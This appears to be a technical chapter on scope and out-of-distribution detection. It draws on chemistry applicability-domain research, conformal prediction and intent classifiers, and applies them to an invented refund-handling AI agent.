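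In *Assessment of Machine Learning Reliability Methods for Quantifying the Applicability Domain*, Toplak, Mocnik and colleagues (2014) tested how strongly ten scores correlated with the size of the error, using 20 data sets and three kinds of model that predict a number. The two scores based on Mahalanobis distance ranked last in most of the experiments. One measured distance from the average compound and the other from the nearest neighbours, so using neighbours did not make the method work well here.

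The best score depended on the kind of model. For two of the three kinds, a good choice was the model's average error on the most similar compounds, measured with those compounds left out of its training. This is close to the local success rate that the shop computes from neighbouring tests, so the result is encouraging.

But even the best correlations were only about 0.5, so a score accounted for about a quarter of the variation in error. Toplak and colleagues also used one ensemble-based score to classify compounds in the ten smaller data sets as inside or outside the domain. The domain contained between 3% and 47% of compounds. The average error inside it was lower than for all compounds in eight of the ten sets, and higher in the other two.

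Much of this work used random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees. Sheridan (2013), in *Using random forest to model the domain applicability of another random forest*, trained a second forest to predict the first one's errors. Of seven candidate measures tested across ten data sets, the spread among the trees' predictions and the predicted value itself seemed to be enough. Neither requires comparing the new compound with the training compounds, so on this evidence a developer might reasonably stop measuring the distance between them.

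### Confident predictions on unfamiliar ground

Most of these comparisons give little evidence about unfamiliar cases. Klingspohn and colleagues and Toplak and colleagues split their data into training and test sets at random, so nearly every test compound resembled compounds in the training set. Such a test leaves out the unfamiliar cases that a scope detector has to handle.

*Molecular Similarity-Based Domain Applicability Metric Efficiently Identifies Out-of-Domain Compounds* describes experiments in which a small share of the test compounds were outside the training domain. For those compounds, a similarity measure was significantly better than the spread of a random forest's predictions at identifying unreliable ones. For compounds inside the domain, the spread was slightly but consistently better. Sheridan (2015), in *The relative importance of domain applicability metrics for estimating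 prediction errors*, also found that the usefulness of each measure varies with the diversity of the training set.

The trees in a random forest can give similar predictions even when those predictions are unreliable, because each tree predicts by averaging the training cases that ended up in the same branch. Suppose a chemist trains a forest on the toxicity of alcohols from ethanol (2 carbon atoms) to heptanol (7). For any heavier alcohol, each tree returns a value close to that of the heaviest alcohols in its own sample. The predictions therefore vary no more between trees for an alcohol with 18 carbon atoms than for one with 8, although the prediction for the heavier alcohol is much less reliable.

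Other models have the same weakness. The chapter on equivocal zones describes a linear model of daily passenger numbers at a Chicago railway station, fitted to data from 2001 to 2016. Its typical error was about 870 passengers on the held-out last two weeks of that period, and about 17,200 in June 2020, during the pandemic. On 4 June 2020, the model predicted 21,300 passengers, with a 95% interval from 17,100 to 25,400, but about 1,660 came. The intervals were about as wide as in 2016. Simply measuring how far the inputs were from the centre of the training data would have caught the problem, because the June 2020 inputs were farther out than over 99% of the training days.

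In one example from *Explicit Applicability Domain Calculations Can Help Determine When Uncertainty Estimates Are Less Reliable*, Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson (2026) predicted how strongly compounds block an enzyme, with intervals that should contain the measured value 68% of the time. The intervals contained it for 69% of compounds held out at random, but for only 61% when the researchers held out whole clusters of similar compounds. In the cluster test, the typical error was about a quarter larger than in the random test, but the intervals were only a tenth wider.

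A nearest-neighbour check then divided new compounds into familiar and unfamiliar ones. The stated uncertainty was usually less trustworthy for the unfamiliar compounds, although many of the differences were not statistically significant. In one group of 12 data sets, the share that showed the expected pattern ranged from 25% to 92%, depending on the measure and the test set.

So disagreement works best on familiar cases, and distance is a better guide for unfamiliar ones. This supports Hanser's order of questions, so the shop should check the payment method and the neighbouring tests first, and sample plans only for the requests that pass.

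### Sampling an agent's plans

The shop cannot train a hundred language models, but it can run one agent many times. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same request can lead to different plans. The shop has the agent generate these plans without carrying them out, because ten full runs could send ten payments.

It then has to decide which plans count as the same. For refunds, ordinary code can group them by their consequences: the amount, the card that receives it, and the records that change. Differences in wording, or in the order in which the agent looks things up, don't matter. For written answers, another language model can judge whether two texts mean the same thing. Researchers call the resulting measure semantic entropy. If a share $p_i$ of the plans falls into group $i$, the entropy is

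$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

For the kettle, with groups of six, three and one, this is

$$H = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.90$$

With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. Ten identical plans have an entropy of 0, and ten different ones have $\ln 10$, or about 2.30. If the shop compared the plans word for word, it might get 2.30 for ten plans that all refund €60 but are worded differently, and raise a false alarm.

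An entropy of 0.90 has no fixed meaning until the shop compares it with results, just as chemists compare spread with error. Suppose the shop samples ten plans for each of its 500 tests and finds the following:

| Ten sampled plans (invented) | Tests | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 420 | 18 | 4% |
| One or two differ from the largest group | 55 | 11 | 20% |
| More than two differ from the largest group | 25 | 11 | 44% |

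The kettle belongs in the bottom row, so the shop has good reason to hold it back. If staff reviewed every request where the plans differed at all, they would look at 16% of requests and catch 22 of the 40 failures.

In the other 18 failures, all ten plans were identical. Some of these could be bad luck. If each plan has a one-in-ten chance of containing a certain mistake, there is about a 35% chance that none of the ten will contain it ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$). More samples would help in those cases.

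Comparing repeated plans would not help if the agent makes the same mistake every time. Suppose the payment tool expects amounts in the smallest unit of a currency, so that €60 becomes 6,000 cents. The yen has no smaller unit, but the agent also multiplies a ¥9,000 refund by 100 and orders a payment of ¥900,000. If the agent drafts ten plans and all of them do this, the entropy across the plans is zero even though every plan is wrong. Consistent failure seems common in practice. In the METR data that Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed, repeated attempts at a task usually all succeeded or all failed.

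The shop also has to leave some randomness in the sampling. Without it, the ten plans will be nearly identical whatever the request, so their agreement isn't evidence that the request is within the agent's validated scope.

### When several models share a mistake

A second model from another developer might catch the yen error, but its agreement means less if the two models tend to fail on the same tasks. Suppose three models each fail on 10% of tasks. If their failures are independent, all three fail together on 0.1% of tasks. If half of each model's failures come from a gap that all three share, they fail together on just over 5%, about fifty times as often. Adding more models with the same gap would not bring this below 5%.

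The overlap was large among the Ames models. If two models were each right on 80% of compounds and their errors were independent, they would agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2$, or 68%. On average, pairs of the 29 models agreed on 83%. At 80% accuracy, both models in a pair would then be wrong on about 11.5% of compounds, instead of the 4% expected from independent errors. Some of this overlap must come from errors in the laboratory results, which would make every model look wrong at once. But the models also learned from the same training compounds, and Sushko found that the same compounds were easy for all of them, whichever descriptors or methods the teams had used.

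In two cases, different teams had built random forests with the same kind of descriptors, and the two models in each pair agreed on about 95% of compounds. Checking one such model against the other adds very little information, even though they come from different laboratories.

Language models from different companies have probably learned from much of the same public text. In the invented shop, they would also be given the same refund policy and the same description of the payment tool. If that description leaves out the yen, a second model may well multiply by 100 too. A few lines of code that compare the refund with the price on the order would be a more independent check than a third language model, and much cheaper. If the shop does use several models, its records should list what the models have in common. The OECD's reporting format for results based on several predictions would be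 a natural starting point for those records.

### Asking the agent how likely it is to succeed

The easiest warning sign to get is the agent's own estimate of its probability of success. The shop can ask for this estimate when the request arrives, after the agent has made a plan, or after it has finished. A later estimate can draw on more information, such as an error message from a tool, but once the agent has paid a refund, a low estimate can only prompt a correction. For refunds, the best time to ask is probably after the agent has made a plan and before it pays.

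These estimates are well calibrated if the agent succeeds on about 90% of the tasks to which it gives 90%. They discriminate well if successful tasks get higher estimates than failed ones, which AUROC measures. An agent that answered "92%" every time would be perfectly calibrated on the shop's 500 tests, because it passed 460 of them, but its estimates would be useless for detecting failures. An agent that gave 99% to every success and 98% to every failure would be badly overconfident, but the shop could catch every failure by setting its alarm between the two numbers. Discrimination therefore matters more for detecting out-of-scope tasks, and the shop can correct poor calibration with a table like the one for sampled plans.

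Evidence described earlier gives some reason to doubt that agents distinguish well enough between tasks they can and cannot handle. The drug-discovery agent seldom recognised that a molecule was outside its scope. Zhou and colleagues also mention studies in which a model's own uncertainty predicted success no better than outside predictors did.

The shop can use its existing tests to find out how well its agent's stated confidence separates successes from failures. Suppose the agent states a probability of success after each plan. It gives 95% or more on 470 of the 500 tests and fails 32 of those, or 7%. It gives less than 95% on the other 30 and fails 8, or 27%. A low estimate is then worth acting on, since it takes almost no effort to obtain and points to tasks that fail about four times as often. But 32 of the 40 failures came with an estimate of at least 95%, so every request with a high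 estimate should still go through the checks on payment method and neighbouring tests.

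## Setting the alarm threshold with conformal prediction

To use a score such as $D^2$ or the entropy of ten plans as an alarm, somebody has to pick a cut-off. Chemists usually choose one by convention, such as three times the average leverage or the average distance plus half a standard deviation. Unless the descriptors follow a normal distribution, nobody can say in advance how often such a cut-off will flag an ordinary case.

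Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2022) used the second convention in *In Silico Identification of Anti-SARS-CoV-2 Medicinal Plants Using Cheminformatics and Machine Learning*, where they screened 6,526 compounds from medicinal plants for activity against the virus that causes COVID-19. The average distance among their 214 training compounds was 11.614, with a standard deviation of 2.660, so the limit was 12.944. Only four of the 6,526 compounds fell outside it. Liang and colleagues took this as a sign that the predictions were relatively reliable, but a limit set far too high would have given the same result. Flavonoids made up 39% of the compounds predicted to be active, yet they were not among the ten most common classes of the known active compounds.

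Conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold from a stated error rate instead of by convention. It works with any nonconformity score, a number that measures how unusual a case is compared with reference cases. It assumes that the new case and the past cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

### A threshold from counting

The invented shop has 400 tests of single-item refunds in euros, the only kind inside its agent's validated scope. To build an alarm from them, it takes these steps:

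1. Use 201 of the tests to fix the score. For the squared Mahalanobis distance, these tests supply the means and the covariance matrix.
2. Compute the score of each of the other 199 tests, which form the calibration set.
3. Compute the new request's score, and count the calibration scores that are at least as high.
4. Turn the count into a p-value, and flag the request if the p-value is 0.05 or less.

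With $n$ calibration scores $s_1$ to $s_n$ and a new score $s$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

For the refund request on a €20 order, the agent plans 14 tool calls and $D^2$ is 14.5. If three of the 199 calibration refunds score at least that high, then $p = (3+1)/(199+1) = 0.02$, and the shop flags the request. Under a normal distribution, only about 0.07% of ordinary refunds would score that high. The conformal estimate is higher because the calibration refunds include more extreme cases than a normal distribution predicts, and the shop can calculate it without knowing the distribution's shape.

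The guarantee comes from ranking the 200 scores of the calibration refunds and the new request together. If the new request is exchangeable with the calibration refunds, its score is equally likely to have any rank, so it has a 10 in 200, or 5%, chance of being among the ten highest. This holds for any distribution and any score, even a crude one. Ties can only make false alarms rarer. The score must be chosen without using the calibration refunds, though, because a score fitted to them would make them look more ordinary than a new request.

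With $n$ calibration cases, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$. A test at the 5% level therefore needs at least 19 calibration cases, and one at the 1% level needs 99. The shop has only six calibration cases in foreign currencies, so a separate test for those could not give a p-value below 1/7, or about 0.14, and would never raise an alarm at either level.

This kind of calibration needs scores but no grades. The shop can use recent customer requests that its records confirm as single-item card refunds in euros, even if nobody has checked how the agent handled them. Real requests are also better than staff-written tests, because staff may write tidier requests than customers do, and the two would then not be exchangeable.

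The shop can set the level according to how much time its staff have to check alarms. With 1,000 in-scope requests a day, a 5% level means about 50 false alarms a day on average, and a 1% level means about 10. However, the 1% level would let the €20 request through.

### Unfamiliar cases and plausible answers

The calculation above is a conformal outlier test, which checks whether a case belongs with the calibration cases. Conformal prediction is better known for prediction sets, which list the plausible answers for a case. To build one, the user scores how badly each candidate answer fits the case, then compares that score with the scores of correct answers in the calibration set to get a p-value. The set keeps every candidate with a p-value above 0.05. If the cases are exchangeable, the set contains the correct answer at least 95% of the time, a rate called its coverage.

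Robot planning supplied an early example for agents, a 2023 system called KnowNo, which Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, describe in their survey. KnowNo scores candidate actions and keeps those whose score $f$ is high enough:

$$C(x) = \{\, y : f(y \mid x) \ge 1 - \hat q \,\}$$

Here $x$ is the situation, $y$ is a candidate action, and $\hat q$ comes from the calibration cases. If the set contains one action, the robot carries it out. If it contains several, the robot asks for help.

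The same rule would work for the kettle in the invented shop, where six of ten plans refunded the full price, three deducted the return postage and one refused the refund. Suppose the shop uses these shares as scores and calibration puts the cut-off at 0.25. The full refund and the deduction both score above it and stay in the set, so the agent asks a clerk. For the refund in yen, all ten plans include the same payment, which is a hundred times too large. That payment is the only answer in the set, so the agent pays it without asking.

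| | Prediction set | Outlier test |
|---|---|---|
| What it shows | Which answers remain plausible | Whether the task looks unlike the calibration tasks |
| What calibration needs | Tasks with known correct answers | Tasks known to be in scope |
| Guarantee at the 5% level | The set misses the correct answer on at most 5% of tasks | The test flags at most 5% of in-scope tasks |
| On an out-of-scope task | The guarantee no longer holds | The guarantee never applied, and a low p-value is the hoped-for result |

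### Adoption in drug discovery

In *Concepts and Applications of Conformal Prediction in Computational Drug Discovery*, Cortés-Ciriano and Bender (2019) credit Norinder and colleagues with introducing the method to QSAR modelling in 2014. Norinder and colleagues tested it on ten public data sets and offered it as an alternative to defining an applicability domain. According to the review, chemists usually tested a domain measure by checking whether errors grew with distance from the training set. Users can't tell from such a correlation what share of predictions will be wrong, but they can set that share with a conformal predictor. Chemists could also keep their existing measures, because any distance to the training set can serve as the nonconformity score. Most chemists set the confidence level at 80%, which would be far too low for an agent that makes payments.

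Cortés-Ciriano and Bender show how an overall guarantee can hide errors on a rare class. They predicted which of 5,207 compounds strongly block the hERG channel, a potassium channel that helps keep the heartbeat regular. Only 332 were active. A random forest, calibrated on all compounds together at 80% confidence, marked 1,242 test predictions as reliable, and 98% of those were correct. But only 28 of the 1,242 compounds were active, and the model called 24 of those inactive, so the 98% would have badly misled a chemist trying to avoid compounds that could harm patients' hearts.

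Class-wise calibration, or Mondrian conformal prediction, fixes much of this. It keeps a separate list of calibration scores for each class and compares a new compound with each list. At 80% confidence, the resulting sets contained the right class for 77% of active compounds and 81% of inactive ones.

With two classes, a compound can receive one of four sets: active, inactive, both or neither. A set with both classes means that the evidence does not distinguish between them. An empty set means that the compound fits neither class, which the review treats as a sign that it is outside the applicability domain. This interpretation needs care because raising the confidence level makes empty sets rarer and two-class sets more common for the same compounds. An unfamiliar compound can also receive a single class if the score measures only how strongly the trees in a random forest agree.

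Coverage is also easy to mistake for accuracy. The general guarantee covers all prediction sets together, including sets that contain both classes, which can never be wrong. It is therefore weaker than the review's claim that at 80% confidence at least 80% of the predictions marked reliable will be correct. Suppose 500 of 1,000 compounds receive both classes and the other 500 receive one. The guarantee allows 200 errors in total, and all of them could be among the 500 single-class predictions, so 40% of those could be wrong.

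*Studying and mitigating the effects of data drifts on ML model performance* classifies conformal prediction as a method for estimating confidence rather than detecting novelty. This is fair for the usual scores, which come from the model's output, but the same calculation detects novelty if the score is a distance from the reference set.

### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

Prediction sets lose their coverage guarantee on the tasks that a scope detector has to find. Out-of-scope tasks are usually not exchangeable with the in-scope tasks used for calibration, so a 95% coverage guarantee doesn't apply to them.

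The loss can be large even when new cases look fairly similar to old ones. In *Assessing the calibration in toxicological in vitro models with conformal prediction*, Morger, Svensson and colleagues (2021) predicted the results of 12 laboratory tests of toxicity. The chemicals came from a public competition that had released its data in three batches. The researchers trained on the first batch, allowed an error rate of 20%, and measured how often the sets missed the right class:

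| Training and calibration | Chemicals predicted | Error rate | Sets with a single class |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | Held-out part of the first batch | 17% | 77% |
| First batch | Third batch | 31% | 72% |
| First batch plus second batch | Third batch | 23% | 71% |
| Trained on first batch, calibrated on second | Third batch | 21% | 51% |
| Trained on first batch, calibrated on half of the third | Other half of the third batch | 18% | 50% |

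The share of single-class sets barely changed when the error rate rose from 17% to 31%, so it gave little warning of the problem. Swapping the calibration set for about 250 newer chemicals nearly restored the target error rate without retraining, but mainly by producing more sets with both classes. If empty sets were rare, the single-class answers were wrong about 43% of the time before the swap ($0.31/0.72$) and 41% after it ($0.21/0.51$). These figures are rough because they use averages over the 12 tests, but they suggest that recalibration made the sets better reflect the model's uncertainty without making the single-class answers much more accurate. Morger and colleagues point out that a new calibration set does not change the underlying model's applicability domain.

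An outlier test avoids this problem because exchangeability is its null hypothesis. A low p-value means either that the request is in scope and got an extreme score by chance, or that it is not exchangeable with the calibration cases. The guarantee covers only in-scope requests, so it still holds when out-of-scope requests arrive.

A high p-value is much weaker evidence. The €100 split payment is indistinguishable from an average refund on the shop's two descriptors, so all 199 calibration scores are at least as high as its own, and its p-value is 200/200, or 1.

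The shop can use both methods if it runs the outlier test first. Suppose the test lets through 95% of in-scope requests, and the prediction sets miss the correct answer on at most 10% of all in-scope requests. The sets then miss it on at most $0.10/0.95$, or 10.5%, of the in-scope requests that get through. The miss rate on out-of-scope requests that get through still has no bound.

### Averages hidden in the false alarm rate

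The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets that a shop might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that this may not satisfy a company that has only one. If scores vary continuously, the true false alarm rate for a single calibration set follows a beta distribution:

$$\text{false alarm rate} \sim \text{Beta}(\ell,\; n+1-\ell), \qquad \ell = \lfloor (n+1)\varepsilon \rfloor$$

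where $\varepsilon$ is the chosen level. With 199 scores and a 5% level, this is Beta(10, 190). Its mean is 5%, but 95% of calibration sets give a true rate between about 2.4% and 8.4%. An unlucky shop would therefore have false alarms well above 5% every day until it recalibrated. The relative spread shrinks roughly with the square root of $n\varepsilon$, so halving it takes about four times as many calibration cases.

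A stricter cut-off protects the shop against this bad luck. If the shop flags only requests with a p-value of 0.025 or less, $\ell$ falls to 5, and the beta distribution gives a 97% chance that the true rate is below 5%. The shop would still flag the €20 request, but it would miss some out-of-scope requests that the looser cut-off catches.

The false alarm rate is also an average over tasks. Suppose a tenth of in-scope refunds are for orders above €500, and the test flags 41% of those and 1% of the rest. The overall false alarm rate is the guaranteed 5%, but about four in ten customers with expensive orders have to wait for a clerk. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an exact guarantee for every kind of case is generally impossible with a finite sample. The shop can still calibrate separately for a few groups chosen in advance, as chemists do for active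 and inactive compounds, but each group then needs its own calibration cases.

### No guarantee of detection

Calibration sets how often the alarm flags in-scope tasks, but the ability to detect out-of-scope tasks has to come from the score. A program that flagged 5% of requests at random would have a false alarm rate of 5%, and it would detect only 5% of out-of-scope tasks.

Results for language models show how much this matters. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, built conformal tests that screen requests to a language model before it answers, using the model's internal activations. One score was a linear classifier trained on examples of in-scope and out-of-scope text, and another was the Mahalanobis distance from in-scope text. They calibrated both for a false alarm rate of about 5%, then measured the share of inputs that each one flagged:

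| In-scope inputs | New inputs | Flagged by linear score | Flagged by Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | More film reviews | 6% | 5% |
| Film reviews | Sentences from a translation data set | 100% | 100% |
| Travel requests | Banking requests | 94% | 92% |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from a reasoning test | 40% | 0% |
| 38 kinds of banking request | 39 other kinds of banking request | 4% | 18% |
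| Banking requests | The same requests, reworded | 13% | 100% |

The false alarm rate on fresh film reviews was close to its target, as the theory predicts. Detection ranged from perfect to useless. The fifth row is closest to the shop's problem, since refunds on split payments are one kind of refund. In that row, the linear score detected no more than random flagging would. In a separate comparison on one model, a linear score ranked banking requests well (AUROC 0.96), so this failure may depend on the set-up.

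For the newsgroup posts, the Mahalanobis distance flagged none of the new inputs, even though its AUROC was 0.84. The new inputs scored higher than the posts on average, but not high enough to pass the threshold, so a developer who looked only at AUROC would have wrongly expected a useful alarm.

The reworded requests produced the opposite error. Another language model had rephrased them without changing what the customer wanted, and the Mahalanobis distance flagged every one. The test correctly detected a change in the inputs, but the requests were still within the service's scope. A shop that calibrates on staff-written requests could get the same false alarms when real customers word theirs differently.

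Even a better score cannot provide a general guarantee of detection without some assumption about what out-of-scope tasks look like. If a detector accepts 95% of in-scope tasks, there could always be a new kind of task whose descriptors all fall within the range it accepts, and the detector would miss every task of that kind.

Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove several theorems showing that no algorithm can learn OOD detection in certain settings. They also find that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the existing theory highly pessimistic. They distinguish uniform learnability, where the same number of examples must suffice for every distribution, from non-uniform learnability, where the number may vary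 with the distribution. Several of the negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement.

The shop knows a good deal about how refunds can differ, so it can still measure detection separately for split payments, bundles and currencies without decimal places. But those measurements wouldn't give a detection rate for a kind of request that nobody has thought of.

### Known shifts in the mix of tasks

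Sometimes the shop knows how its requests are changing. Suppose 159 of the 199 calibration refunds are for orders below €200 and 40, or about 20%, are for larger orders. In December, larger orders rise to 60% of requests. The calibration set no longer matches the traffic, although it contains examples of both sizes.

Weighted conformal methods correct for this by counting each calibration case according to how common its kind has become. *ConfHit* (2026), which uses conformal p-values in generative design, cites a 2019 paper by Tibshirani and colleagues for the version with a single new case. If $w(x)$ is the share of a kind of task in the new traffic divided by its share in the calibration set, the p-value becomes

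$$p_w = \frac{w(x) + \sum_{i:\, s_i \ge s} w(x_i)}{w(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)}$$

Smaller orders get a weight of $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$ and larger ones a weight of $0.6/0.2 = 3$. Suppose a new request concerns a larger order, and three calibration refunds score at least as high, all of them for larger orders too. The ordinary p-value is 0.02. The weighted one is

$$p_w = \frac{3 + 3 \times 3}{3 + 159 \times 0.5 + 40 \times 3} = \frac{12}{202.5} \approx 0.059$$

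so the shop no longer flags the request at the 5% level. That is reasonable, because such requests have become ordinary and the shop has tested larger orders.

The correction works only if the weights are right and nothing but the mix of tasks has changed. It fails for any kind of task that is missing from the calibration set. A split payment has a calibration share of zero, so its weight would be infinite. As $w(x)$ grows, $p_w$ approaches 1, so the detector would accept the split payment as in scope. In a scope detector, weights are therefore safe only for adjusting the mix among kinds of task that the shop has already validated.

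Lin and colleagues mention two other extensions. One adjusts the error level as results come in. This requires the shop to learn about mistakes quickly, but it may not discover a wrong refund until the customer complains. The other extension gives a weaker guarantee when the departure from exchangeability is limited.

The shop can look for unannounced shifts by tracking its alarms. Li, Wang and colleagues keep a running score that starts at 1 and is updated after each request. If $\varepsilon$ is the highest alarm rate expected on ordinary traffic and $p_1$ is a higher rate chosen in advance, an alarm multiplies the score by $p_1/\varepsilon$, and a request without an alarm multiplies it by $(1-p_1)/(1-\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $p_1 = 0.20$, the factors are 4 and about 0.84. If the true alarm rate stays at or below 5%, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most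 one in twenty, however often the shop checks it.

Eight alarms in 40 requests would bring the score to about 270, which is strong evidence that the traffic has changed. Two alarms would leave it at about 0.02. To use this score, the shop should flag individual requests at the stricter cut-off of 0.025, because the true alarm rate on ordinary traffic could already be 8% with the looser one.

### Specialised models and agents

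Outlier tests also exist for language models that specialise in one field. Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemantic Dropout*, studied one model for eye medicine and one for mental health. They switched off more and more neurons in a layer until the meaning of the model's answer changed. They hypothesised that this would take more neurons for questions inside the model's speciality than for questions outside it, so the nonconformity score was 1 minus the share of neurons they had to switch off.

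The eye model's false alarm rate stayed below the chosen level at every setting from 5% to 50%. The mental-health model's rate exceeded the chosen level at some of the higher settings, which the researchers attribute to calibration data that did not represent the model's field well enough. Their method beat the baselines by 2% to 37% in AUROC, but the baselines also used neuron removal, so the gain is weak evidence of how the method compares with simpler scores. The method also needs access to individual neurons, so it cannot be used with most rented models.

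Gupta and colleagues' way of combining tests would still be useful to the shop. They computed a separate p-value for each of three layers and merged them with formulas that keep the false alarm guarantee even when the p-values depend on one another. The simplest formula multiplies the lowest p-value by the number of tests, and another doubles the average p-value.

Suppose the shop scores the €20 request in three ways and gets p-values of 0.02 for distance, 0.30 for disagreement between plans and 0.40 for the agent's stated confidence. The first formula gives 0.06 and the second gives 0.48, so neither flags the request at the 5% level, although the distance test alone would have. If the shop instead raised an alarm whenever any p-value was 0.05 or less, its false alarm rate could be as high as 15%. The shop should therefore choose its scores and the formula in advance, and leave out any score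 that has not helped predict failures on the reference set.

Agents that work over many steps pose another problem because each step depends on the earlier ones, so the steps are not exchangeable. Lin and colleagues say standard conformal methods do not directly cover such runs. In their core collection of 120 papers on uncertainty in language models and agents, they count one that applies conformal methods to tool use and none that applies them to planning, although they discuss KnowNo separately.

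The shop can avoid this difficulty by treating each whole task as one case. Before the first payment, it computes a single score from the order record and the agent's plan, and compares it with scores computed at the same point in earlier tasks. The steps within a task can then depend on one another in any way, as long as the tasks are exchangeable. Repeated checks during a run would need a different calibration, since each extra check is another chance of a false alarm.

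## Screening requests with written rules, classifiers and instructed refusal

The distances and p-values described so far all depend on a set of tested tasks, but companies also screen requests in simpler ways that they can set up before testing anything. A developer can write a list of allowed and excluded tasks, train a classifier to recognise requests that don't belong, or use the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any user's message, to tell it to refuse them. These filters mostly check a request's topic, so they can let through a refund request that is unlike any the agent was tested on.

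### Lists of allowed and excluded tasks

The invented shop's scope statement excludes parts of discounted bundles, much as a user of the fish-toxicity equation might exclude α,β-unsaturated esters. Both exclusions are based on measured failures. They are also easy to apply, because code can check an order record for a bundle or a molecule's recorded structure for the reactive double bond.

Exclusions for assistants often exist for a different reason. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes an assistant on a clinical research platform meant only to answer questions about configuration and documentation. If a user asks it for a diagnosis, answering could breach regulations even if the answer is correct. Unlike the exclusion on bundles, this one could not be lifted by passing enough tests. The shop should record the reason next to each exclusion, so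 that nobody removes a prohibition just because the agent has become good at the task.

A list of exclusions also lets through any task its writer didn't think of. If the shop's list named only bundles, the split payment would pass. A list of allowed tasks, such as "one item, in euros, paid for with one card", would stop it. Delcourt, Baek and colleagues argue for this approach by analogy with computer security, where administrators block access by default and then allow specific uses. Blocking by default follows from the definition of validated scope, since an untested task is outside it.

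Some rules require interpretation, and language models do not interpret long policies reliably. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) paired 1,000 conversations with written safety policies of about 20 rules each and asked models to name every rule that a conversation broke. The best model, GPT-5.5, named exactly the right set in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent. The figure fell to 35.3% when some rules made exceptions to others or applied only under certain conditions, and to 12.9% when the policies were rewritten around fictional concepts.

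Exact match is a strict measure. A model that judged each of 20 rules correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole set right only 54% of the time. The drop caused by exceptions is more relevant to the shop, because its rule "no bundles, unless the customer returns every item" contains an exception. Ordinary code can apply that rule to an order record without misreading it.

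### Classifiers since CLINC150

Chatbot researchers call the action a user wants an intent, and they have studied out-of-scope intents for years. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced the data set now known as CLINC150. It has 22,500 queries covering 150 intents, such as transferring money or changing a language setting, and 1,200 queries that match none of them. The out-of-scope queries were hard to collect. When crowd workers received prompts designed to produce them, only about 69% of the queries they wrote were out of scope.

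Larson and colleagues tried three ways of catching these queries: adding "out of scope" as a 151st intent, rejecting queries when the classifier's highest probability was low, and running a separate yes-or-no classifier first. The best detection rate was only 66%, although the best classifiers identified about 96% of in-scope intents correctly.

In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) repeated the test with a fine-tuned classifier and with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic. Claude received the list of intents but no training examples.

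| System | Out-of-scope training examples | In-scope queries given the right intent | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned (2019) | 250 | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Rasa, a chatbot platform (2019) | 250 | 90.9% | 66.0% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned (2026) | 250 | 96.0% | 58.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2026) | None | 89.2% | 85.6% |

The fine-tuned classifiers barely differ, which is unsurprising because RoBERTa also dates from 2019. Claude detected far more out-of-scope queries, but the published scores imply that it also wrongly flagged about 160 of the 4,500 in-scope queries, while RoBERTa flagged about 10. If RoBERTa had been set to reject more readily, it would have caught more out-of-scope queries too, so the comparison somewhat overstates Claude's advantage.

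Claude's median response took about a second, compared with 2.4 milliseconds for RoBERTa, and cost $0.25 per thousand queries, but neither the delay nor the cost matters much when handling a refund.

Rodrigues and Vas also trained a classifier on 75 of the intents and tested it on the other 75. It scored 0% because it can only output labels it was trained on. Claude scored 94% when given the new list. A shop that screens with a language model could add "refunds in yen" to its list within a minute. But the agent would still fail on those refunds, so the shop should extend the list only after the tests support it.

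Some recent detectors closely resemble the chemists' methods. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*, turn each training query into an embedding and divide each intent's queries into two clusters. They accept a new query if it falls within the radius of at least one cluster. The radius is

$$r = \mu + \lambda\sigma$$

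where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances from a cluster's queries to its centre. For CLINC150 they set $\lambda$ to 0.5, the same half standard deviation that chemists often use by convention. If the distances were normally distributed, about 31% of a cluster's own training queries would fall outside its radius, although another cluster might still accept them. A conformal threshold would let the developer choose the false alarm rate instead.

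Xu and colleagues report that every method they tested got worse as the number of known intents grew, which they attribute to greater overlap in meaning between known and unknown requests. Part of the drop may come from their measure, F1, which depends on precision. More known intents leave fewer unknown queries in the test, so the same false alarm rate produces lower precision. But similarity does make detection harder. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* found that requests similar in style to the in-scope ones were much harder to detect than requests from a different domain.

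### Classifiers that read the developer's instructions

Newer classifiers take a description of the assistant's job as input, so one classifier can serve many assistants. Chua, Chan and Khoo built one for Singapore's Government Technology Agency and describe it in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024). They call a request off-topic if it is irrelevant to the domain or scope in the system prompt. Real requests rarely exist before launch, so they had GPT-4o generate pairs of system prompts and user requests, some on-topic and some not.

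| Method | Share of off-topic requests flagged | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier that reads both texts together | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-4o instructed to refuse | 97% | 94% |
| Similarity between the two texts' embeddings | 42% | 97% |

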